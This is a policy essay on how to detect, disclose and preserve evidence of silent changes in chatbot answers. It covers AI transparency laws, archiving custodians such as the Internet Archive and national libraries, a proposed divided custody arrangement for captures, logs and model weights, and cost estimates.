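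These rules bind the vendors. If Google or xAI had altered the models behind America.gov, the General Services Administration (GSA) might have a contractual right to an explanation. If the GSA or the White House's design studio had edited the chatbot's instructions, a vendor contract would give the public no information about the change. Whether the agency must keep the chatbot's answers as federal records is a separate question under the Federal Records Act.

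California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to publish a transparency report when they release a new model or a substantially modified version. Companies may redact trade secrets and security details, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. The law focuses on catastrophic risk, so it is poorly suited to changes such as a model newly refusing to answer questions about voter fraud. New York's RAISE Act, due to take effect in January 2027, also focuses on severe harms.

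Another California law, AB 2013, applies more broadly. It requires developers to publish documentation of their training data for each update that materially changes a generative system's functionality or performance, including through fine-tuning. The April 2025 update to GPT-4o could qualify, but the documentation would have to describe only the data and would not need to mention that the answers had become more flattering.

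The newest commitments are voluntary. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027. Until those standards exist, nobody can tell whether auditors will examine changes in political answers or the records needed to detect those changes.

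| Rule | Does it cover changed answers? | Who sees the record? | Must the provider keep answers? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, Article 53 | Indirectly, through updated documentation | Regulators on request; developers get part of it | No |
| EU Code of Practice | Yes for updated model versions; doubtful for prompt edits | Mainly regulators and developers | No; old documentation for ten years |
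| US procurement rules | Yes, if they breach truthfulness or neutrality | The purchasing agency | No general duty |
| California SB 53 | Only with a new or substantially modified model, and for catastrophic risk | The public, with redactions | No; redacted information for five years |
| California AB 2013 | Material updates, but only their training data | The public | No |
| Auditor commitments | Not yet settled | Outside auditors | Not yet settled |

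A court can order a provider to keep answers even when these laws don't require it. In May 2025, a judge in the New York Times' copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT output that it would otherwise have deleted. The duty to keep new output ended that September. The order was for the lawsuit and did not give researchers access. OpenAI objected that it overrode users' choices to delete their chats. A law requiring providers to keep every answer would raise the same objection on a much larger scale. Storing only the answers to a fixed panel of prompts, sent from accounts with no personal history, would avoid most of this problem.

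### Why companies do not announce everything

In August 2026, OpenAI told iPhone users that ChatGPT would now retry once if dictation failed. A company that announces a change this small can also announce that its model has become more willing to answer political questions. Companies change their services too often to describe each experiment, and many changes reach only a few users before engineers abandon them, but this only partly explains why such changes go unannounced.

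Describing a change is harder than noticing it. In August 2024, OpenAI told users it would like to explain exactly how a new version's responses differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still a research problem. This was fair for a model that answers millions of kinds of question. A provider could still publish results for a few subjects, such as elections, health and public benefits, where a changed answer can do particular harm.

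Security can justify withholding details of a change. A precise description of a new filter can help people get around it, and a company may need to install one within hours. But these concerns support delaying the details more than hiding the change. The provider can immediately publish the time of the change and the affected part of the service, then explain the rest when the risk has passed. It can also publish a hash of each system prompt, so that outsiders can tell when the text changed without seeing it.

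Companies also want to protect trade secrets, such as training data and reward methods, but a useful notice need not reveal them. A company could report, for example, that refusals on election questions rose from 5 to 15 percent on a certain date. After the GPT-4o failure, OpenAI disclosed more about its reward signals than such a notice would require.

To keep the number of notices manageable, a provider could run a public panel on each new version and announce any change of at least five percentage points in refusals or in correct answers on a subject. Collecting enough answers to detect a rise in refusals from 5 to 10 percent would cost roughly $2 per question, based on the average cost in the 2024 election study. Providers could also be required to announce any change to instructions about a named politician, party or election, whatever its measured effect, because a short panel might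 miss it.

Each new version should be compared with the last one the provider described publicly, not the previous one. Otherwise, four updates could each raise refusals by four points, for a total of 16, without the provider issuing a notice.

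## Who should hold the records

Nobody can check a provider's account of a change unless someone has kept the evidence. A custodian is the body that keeps records and decides who may see them. The best custodian depends on the record, because some files are harmless to publish and others would be dangerous to copy.

### Three kinds of record

In the dispute over America.gov, for example, repeated captures from 29 and 30 September would show how far the refusal rate rose. The operator's change history would show whether someone edited the instructions or turned on a filter. With the old weights, an investigator could rerun the election questions with and without the edit, and try questions that nobody asked at the time.

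Captures are the easiest records to share because the files are small and outsiders can make them without the provider's help. Sharing them widely also helps people find errors sooner.

Only the provider or deployer can write the change history, since nobody else knows when an engineer altered a filter. These companies also hold logs of users' conversations, which may include medical questions or confessions. To date a change, a custodian needs the change history but usually not the conversation logs.

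Model weights are the hardest records to hand over, because a thief could run the model without its filters and a rival could use it without paying for the training.

### How the candidates compare

In the table, independence means the custodian has nothing to gain or lose from what the records show. Evidential weight means how far a court or sceptical reader could rely on the records.

| Custodian | Independence | Permanence | Access | Money | Legal protection | Evidential weight |
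| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Provider | Low | Life of the company | At its discretion | Ample | Large legal staff | Good on internal facts, poor in its own defence |
| Internet Archive | High | 30 years so far | Free, online | Modest | Often in court | High for captures |
| National library | High towards companies, lower towards the state | Very long | Often only on the premises | Taxes | Copyright exceptions in some countries | High |
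| University | High | Often ends with a grant | Open or by application | Grants | University lawyers | High if the full data are available |
| Newsroom or fact-checker | Mixed; some are suing AI companies | Uncertain | Mostly selected findings | Small | Press-freedom law | Good for published cases |
| Regulator or AI safety institute | High towards companies, low towards the state | Depends on policy | Mostly confidential | Taxes | Some can demand documents | High for provider logs |
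| Consortium | High if members are in different countries | High | Varies by record | Shared | Varies by country | High when copies match |

### When a company controls access

Providers already have the weights and the change histories, and they can afford to store both securely. But a company can close access at any time, and researchers who study social media have lost two important data sources this way.

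The first was CrowdTangle, a tool for following public posts on Facebook and Instagram. Brandon Silverman and Matt Garmur created it in 2011, according to OPB's *Meta shutters tool used to fight disinformation, despite outcry* (2024), and Facebook bought the company five years later. Researchers writing for the University of Technology Sydney (UTS, 2024) say they could search posts by keyword and download large datasets. They used it to study far-right accounts during the COVID pandemic and to test whether Facebook's moderation policies curbed vaccine misinformation.

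Meta closed CrowdTangle on 14 August 2024, less than three months before the US presidential election. Ortutay (2024), in *Meta kills off misinformation tracking tool CrowdTangle despite pleas from researchers, journalists*, reported protests from researchers and nonprofits. Meta's *CrowdTangle* (2024) notice directed them to a replacement, the Meta Content Library, which it said met the company's "rigorous privacy and security standards". Applicants must belong to a qualified academic or nonprofit institution, a rule that heise online's *Final end* notes excludes most media companies.

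The EU's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to give vetted researchers access to public data. Meta's CrowdTangle tool inspired that rule, according to CAAD's *Meta sunsets Crowdtangle*, but Meta closed the tool anyway and offered another. A law on chatbot records would have to specify the data, the format and who may apply, because a right of "access" alone leaves those choices to the company.

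The second source was Twitter, which ended the free API access used by many academic projects in 2023, after Elon Musk bought the company. Researchers who had already copied posts still had them. *IIPC Web Archiving Conference 2026 report from the UK Web Archive* (Byrne, 2026) includes a colleague's account of a collection at INA, France's national audiovisual institute, with 1.2 billion tweets, 200 million photos and 25 million videos. INA's copies did not depend on Twitter's later decisions. A chatbot monitor can get the same protection by sending its captures to an outside custodian every day.

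### The Internet Archive

The Internet Archive has long experience, free public access and a head start on recording chatbot answers through Graham's Ask Me Twice project. Its records can also show that an accusation against a company is false. A guest post on the Internet Archive's blog recounts how archived copies of Google's home page disproved a viral claim that Google ignored Donald Trump's 2018 State of the Union address there after promoting Barack Obama's. Google's own copies would probably have persuaded fewer people.

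The Archive's main weakness is that one organisation carries all the risk. Four publishers sued it for scanning and lending books, and won (Burga, 2023, *Internet Archive Loses Lawsuit Over E-Book Copyright Infringement. Here's What to Know*). Record companies sued over old recordings and settled in September 2025 on undisclosed terms. Neither case was about web pages, but the Archive had total assets of $10.7 million in 2024, so a large award could have hurt every collection.

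Attackers took the Internet Archive offline on 9 October 2024. *The Internet Archive is back as a read-only service after cyberattacks* (Warren, 2024) says the Wayback Machine returned within a week, but only for reading. *Web Archive in 2026*, by Archivarix, a company that rebuilds lost websites, says full service returned at the end of the month. A monitor that relied on the Wayback Machine to save models' answers could have lost three of the last four weeks of records before the US presidential election.

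News publishers have also begun to block the Archive's crawlers, fearing that AI companies will take their articles from the Wayback Machine. In January 2026, the journalism site Nieman Lab checked 1,167 news sites and found that 241 disallowed at least one crawler associated with the Archive. Deck and Tameez (2026) reported in *More than 340 local news outlets are limiting the Internet Archive's access* that the count was 382 by May. Blocking probably spread, but the counts are not strictly comparable because in May the reporters also checked for additional crawlers and included sites outside the original list.

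Another widely quoted figure is weaker. The Next Web's *News publishers are blocking the Internet Archive’s Wayback Machine* cites an analysis in which 23 major publications block a crawler called ia_archiverbot. Graham told Deck and Tameez that the Wayback Machine doesn't use that crawler.

No publisher has confirmed to Nieman Lab that an AI company took its articles from the Archive. Graham says the Archive limits bulk downloads and monitors automated traffic. The publishers' concern is still reasonable, since a free copy could weaken their position in negotiations with AI companies.

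These blocks can stop the Archive from saving the articles that chatbot answers cite, though they do not stop it from saving the answers themselves. If a chatbot's account of a court case changes, an observer may be unable to tell whether the newspaper edited its article first. Old captures can also disappear from view. Searches for the Des Moines Register return a message that the address "has been excluded from the Wayback Machine", according to Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive*. An AI company could ask the Archive to exclude its chatbot's pages too.

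### National libraries and legal deposit

Legal deposit requires publishers to give certain libraries a copy of what they publish. In Britain, it also covers websites. The British Library's *Legal deposit and web archiving* describes an annual collection of at least four million UK sites. The libraries have a right to these copies, so they don't need each publisher's permission. The Conference of European National Librarians (CENL, 2025) has published accounts of digital deposit in France, Belgium, Serbia, Estonia and other countries.

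*The Legal Deposit Libraries (Non-Print Works) Regulations 2013* fit chatbots badly. They exclude works that contain personal data and that only a restricted group can see, which would rule out many private chats. They are also written for finished works that a crawler can request, but a chatbot's answer does not exist until someone asks for it.

However, the regulations could cover captures that a monitor publishes. Under them, an online work counts as British if it has a UK domain name, or if the publisher does any of the work of creating or publishing it in the UK. A British university that posted its panel's answers on a public website would probably meet both tests, and the deposit libraries could copy the site under existing law.

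Readers would find those copies hard to use. A library must wait seven days before showing a deposited web page, and may show it on only one terminal at a time. *User access*, a guide to the scheme, confirms that readers can't log in from home. A copyright owner can also ask the library to withhold access for up to three years, long enough to cover an election and most of the winner's term. The library must agree if earlier access would unreasonably harm the owner's interests.

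The rules allow a library to supply a copy for court proceedings, which makes deposited captures useful as evidence. But if the material can be printed, the library must supply it on paper unless the copyright owner agrees otherwise. Nobody can check a file's hash against a printout, so a deposit library works better as a backup than as the only place to read the captures.

Even an archive run by a national library can be unavailable to the public for years. The British Library took the UK Web Archive offline after a cyberattack in October 2023. Bingham (2026) explains in *The UK Web Archive* that curators kept collecting, using crawlers on Amazon's cloud service. Partial public access returned only in October 2026, so the public could not consult the country's archive of election websites during the 2024 general election.

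The attack also cut off readers at Cambridge, whose deposit terminals relied on a service run by the British Library. Varsity's *UL begins restoration of legal deposit after hacking* reported that readers had been without access to more than ten million journal articles for eleven weeks. A later scan found the collections of books and articles intact, according to Cambridge University Libraries. Having several reading rooms did not protect access, because they all depended on one system.

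The United States has no comparable deposit rule for ordinary websites and has relied on voluntary partnerships. In 1996, the Smithsonian Institution and the Internet Archive saved the presidential candidates' websites. Since 2008, the End of Term Web Archive has collected federal websites around the end of each presidential term. Its partners have included the Library of Congress, the Internet Archive and the University of North Texas. No single administration controls all of these institutions, which makes the project a good model for recording a government chatbot. It would have to collect more often, though, because America.gov's answers changed within hours.

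### Universities, newsrooms and fact-checkers

Universities can design a fair panel, protect donors and explain their statistics, but their projects often end when the money runs out or the students graduate. The 2024 election study, for example, stopped a week after the vote. A university library is better suited to keep such data long term than the laboratory that produced them, because keeping old records is part of a library's job.

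Journalists and fact-checkers are good at spotting which changed answer matters and can publish it the same day, but they are less reliable as archivists. Open Access Tracking Project's *Wayback Machine Director* (2026) quotes Graham's account of a visit to the New York Times, which blocks the Wayback Machine. A senior researcher there said the staff had used material from the Wayback Machine "that we can’t even find in our own archives".

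The Times and newspapers owned by the investment firm Alden Global Capital are also suing OpenAI. Their evidence about ChatGPT may be accurate, but OpenAI could argue that the newspapers chose the worst examples. Depositing every capture with a library on the day of the test, including the unremarkable ones, would answer much of that objection.

### Regulators and government chatbots

Regulators have the strongest claim to provider logs because they can have legal power to demand them. The EU's AI Office, for example, can already request a model's technical documentation. AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, have staff who could rerun an old model securely, but their priorities can change. When Britain renamed its institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Most changes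 in political answers would fall under one of those topics.

Government custody is most doubtful when the government runs or buys the chatbot, but there is still a good argument for it. An agency such as the GSA, which runs America.gov, can keep a full log of its own edits and require Google and xAI to do the same in their contracts. Public records law may also let citizens request the files.

The people whose edits are in question may also control the custodian. President Trump dismissed the Archivist of the United States in February 2025 and the Librarian of Congress three months later. Neither dismissal shows that anyone tampered with a record, but a custodian whom the president can dismiss would risk the job by revealing that the White House changed an answer. The GSA should keep the change log, and universities and foreign libraries should hold independent captures. The Government Accountability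 Office, which works for Congress, would be a more credible auditor than another agency under the president.

### The case for shared monitoring

Metaxa and Engler argue that two decades of social media research have shown that researchers can't rely on companies for data. They want foundations and universities to build shared infrastructure for monitoring, and AI companies to offer cheaper access for research. They also call on a future US administration to revive the National Science Foundation's social science directorate and fund a programme on the information ecosystem. They suggest that companies would benefit too, because good evidence can lead to praise and useful advice as well as criticism.

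The first objection is cost, which depends on how broad the monitoring is. The 20-question panel costs about $2,100 a year for six services. AI Watchman's test is much broader, and at its prices, repeating every prompt 20 times each week would cost about $57,000 a year for GPT-4.1 and at least $156,000 for GPT-5. Few research groups can pay that alone, and it would be wasteful for five of them to buy the same answers.

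But if every group used the same panel of questions, they would all miss the same changes, and a provider would have only one test to prepare for. It would be safer for the groups to share storage, capture software and broad routine waves, and for each to add its own questions.

A second obstacle is that many terms of service forbid automated use of a chat app. Metaxa and Engler expect some AI companies to take legal action against researchers, as social media companies have done. In July 2023, for example, X sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had collected data for critical reports on the platform. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024, after the nonprofit had spent almost eight months defending itself.

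Metaxa and Engler therefore propose a safe harbour, a law that protects people from legal claims if they meet certain conditions. It would cover auditing, monitoring and studies of users. Reasonable conditions would include a limit on the number of requests, a ban on collecting other people's chats without consent, and a duty to publish the method. Companies may object that a rival could pose as a monitor to train a model on their answers. The limit on requests would reduce that risk, since a panel needs only 350 answers a day from each service. The law would also have to stop providers from closing a monitor's account in retaliation, because winning a lawsuit wouldn't recover the answers the monitor had been unable to collect.

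Copyright is harder to settle. The provider is unlikely to be the main claimant, since OpenAI's terms, for example, give users its rights in the output. The greater risk is that an answer contains someone else's text. *Preserving balance in the EU digital single market* (Bonadio et al., 2026) discusses a case in which a publisher, Like Company, sued Google in Hungary after its chatbot gave a detailed summary of a press article. If such a summary infringes copyright, an archive that publishes it may infringe too. The custodian could publish short extracts and labels, and keep the complete answer and the cited pages for approved researchers.

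Privacy raises a similar problem even when the monitor uses no real person's account. A chatbot can falsely accuse a living person of a crime, and a public archive would repeat the accusation. The public copy should hide the names of private individuals, but the sealed original can keep them so that a court can see exactly what the chatbot wrote.

### A divided arrangement

No candidate is suitable for all three kinds of record, but they could divide the work:

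- **Captures.** A university team runs the panel and publishes the answers. Each evening it sends the original files to the Internet Archive, a US university library and national libraries in two other countries.
- **Sealed questions.** The team publishes a hash of the sealed file, and two of the libraries keep encrypted copies. They release the questions and answers after a year.
- **Provider logs.** The provider records every change to its models, prompts, filters and routing, with the time and the reason. Each day it sends the libraries a hash of the log, and outside auditors can read the log itself.
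- **Weights.** The provider keeps retired weights, with the prompts and software needed to run them, for ten years. It must answer a limited number of questions a year from the libraries or a court.

The libraries have to exchange the original files. *The Disintegration Loops* (2026), from the web archiving research group WS-DL, explains that archives can't properly archive one another's pages and that quality falls with each generation of copies.

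Suppose refusals on the question about fraud in 2020 rise from 5 to 40 percent on one service in October 2028. The public captures show the day of the rise, and the sealed questions show whether it extends beyond the published wording. The auditors then look up that day in the provider's log. If they find an edit to the system prompt, the provider can run the same model with the old and new prompts. If they find no logged change, they can investigate that gap in the log.

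The libraries must also be able to check that the provider has loaded the right weights. The provider can register a hash of the weights when it releases the model, and an auditor can compare the file with that hash. The libraries should then ask the model sealed questions that it answered years ago and compare the new answers with the stored ones, using a two-sample test. For questions that depend on web search, they can supply the search results saved with the original capture. This test will detect a different model more reliably than a slightly altered one, so the hash is still necessary.

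### Which failures it survives

Copies help only if the same accident can't destroy all of them. Let p be the yearly chance that one library loses its copy, n the number of libraries, and c the chance of a common failure that destroys every copy. If the other losses are independent and nobody replaces a lost copy during the year, the chance of losing everything is

P = c + (1 − c) × pⁿ

Suppose each of three libraries has a 2 percent chance of losing its copy. If those risks are independent, the chance of losing all three copies is eight in a million. If the libraries also share a cloud account that has a 1 percent chance of failing, the chance of losing every copy rises to just over 1 percent, and adding a fourth library to the same account hardly changes it. The libraries therefore need separate passwords, storage companies and legal jurisdictions. They should also fund the software they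 share, because Byrne's colleagues warn that many web archiving tools depend on very small teams.

| Failure | Result under the divided arrangement |
| --- | --- |
| Attack on one library | Other libraries still have the captures |
| Court order or political pressure in one country | Copies elsewhere survive, though local readers may lose access |
| University grant ends | Old captures survive, but new waves stop |
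| Provider closes its API | Old captures survive; new ones must come from the app or from volunteers |
| Provider rewrites its log | The old hashes no longer match |
| Provider never logs a change | Captures may reveal it, but auditors may not find the cause |
| Provider gives monitors special answers | Volunteers' accounts may reveal the difference |
| Provider goes bankrupt | Captures survive, but the weights may be lost |

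A provider's bankruptcy is the largest gap. An independent trustee could hold an encrypted copy of the weights, with the key split among five institutions so that any three together could decrypt it. This would protect the model if the provider collapsed, but it would also give thieves another target. Providers may reasonably refuse until the trustee's security matches their own.

### What it would cost

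Most of the money would be spent on staff. The estimates below cover six services from six providers, with a sealed partner for every question. They assume salaries and overheads of $150,000 a year for monitoring staff and $250,000 for a specialist auditor.

| Item | Rough cost per year |
| --- | --- |
| 1.5 million answers through APIs | $4,200 |
| Labels from a judge model | $300 to $2,400 |
| Four copies of one year's captures, at 1 megabyte each | $1,800 |
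| Three staff to run the panel and the archive | $450,000 |
| One full-time auditor for the six providers | $250,000 |
| Two reruns of old models per provider | $268,000 |

At an assumed $25 per terabyte a month, storage would cost about $18,000 a year after ten years of collecting. The estimate for each rerun covers four weeks of an engineer's time at $5,000 a week, plus 32 chips rented for a day at $3 an hour each. Legal fees, paid web searches and automated browsing in the apps would add to the total, but $1 million a year is a plausible starting point.

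An equal split would be about $170,000 per provider, a small sum for companies of this size. If they pay, they should commit several years of payments to a fund, so that no company can end the monitoring by withholding its next payment.
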